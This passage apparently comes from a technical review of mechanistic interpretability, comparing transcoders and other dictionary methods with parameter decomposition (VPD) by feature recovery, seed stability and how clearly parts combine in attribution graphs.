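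Shabalin and Piotrowski's work on larger dictionaries supports part of this argument. They trained TopK transcoders of increasing size on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The share of the MLP's neurons with a close counterpart among the features rose from 78% with 32,000 features to 93% with 256,000, then stopped rising. Between 256,000 and a million features, the number of features that also appeared in a run with a different random seed grew only from 20,400 to 22,000. Most of the extra features therefore did not come from the MLP's neurons or from anything else that can be recovered reliably by training.

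But VPD also depends on its training text. It defines a subcomponent's importance by its effect on the predictions for that text, and its frequency loss favours splits that suit how often each context appears. Using the original weights constrains the decomposition but doesn't make it unique, and VPD's subcomponents agreed less between random seeds than the features of transcoders trained on MLP outputs.

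The two approaches are also closer than this argument implies. guydar points out that the gated MLPs in many recent models already have the form of a parameter decomposition. A neuron in such an MLP takes two readings, $a$ and $b$, and writes

$$\text{sigmoid}(a)\,a\,b\;p,$$

where $p$ is the direction it writes. The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1, so it acts like an importance that scales one fixed part, $a\,b\,p$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the part contributes 6 times $p$ and the sigmoid reduces this to about 5.3. With every sigmoid set to 1, the parts add up to a simpler network without gates. guydar had not tested whether this helps in practice. Cao and colleagues independently describe a transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, in which the direction that switches a part on is also the direction it reads.

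Activation methods are useful because many questions are about the data passing through a model, such as whether it has recognised a hint, a name or a request for malware. In the layer that doubles everything, a parameter decomposition would show the same operation on every token, while a dictionary could show which concepts were present. Transcoders' specific features, such as those for particular two-word phrases, help answer such questions even if the layer has no separate mechanism for each one.

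Activation methods can also show more explicitly how parts combine. In the local replacement model that underlies a CLT graph, each feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, so the rule linking the nodes is known. A VPD graph contains no such rule, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could compute the model's output from the graph without running the model. To provide one, they would have to describe how the subcomponents combine inside each MLP neuron, which they have only begun to study.
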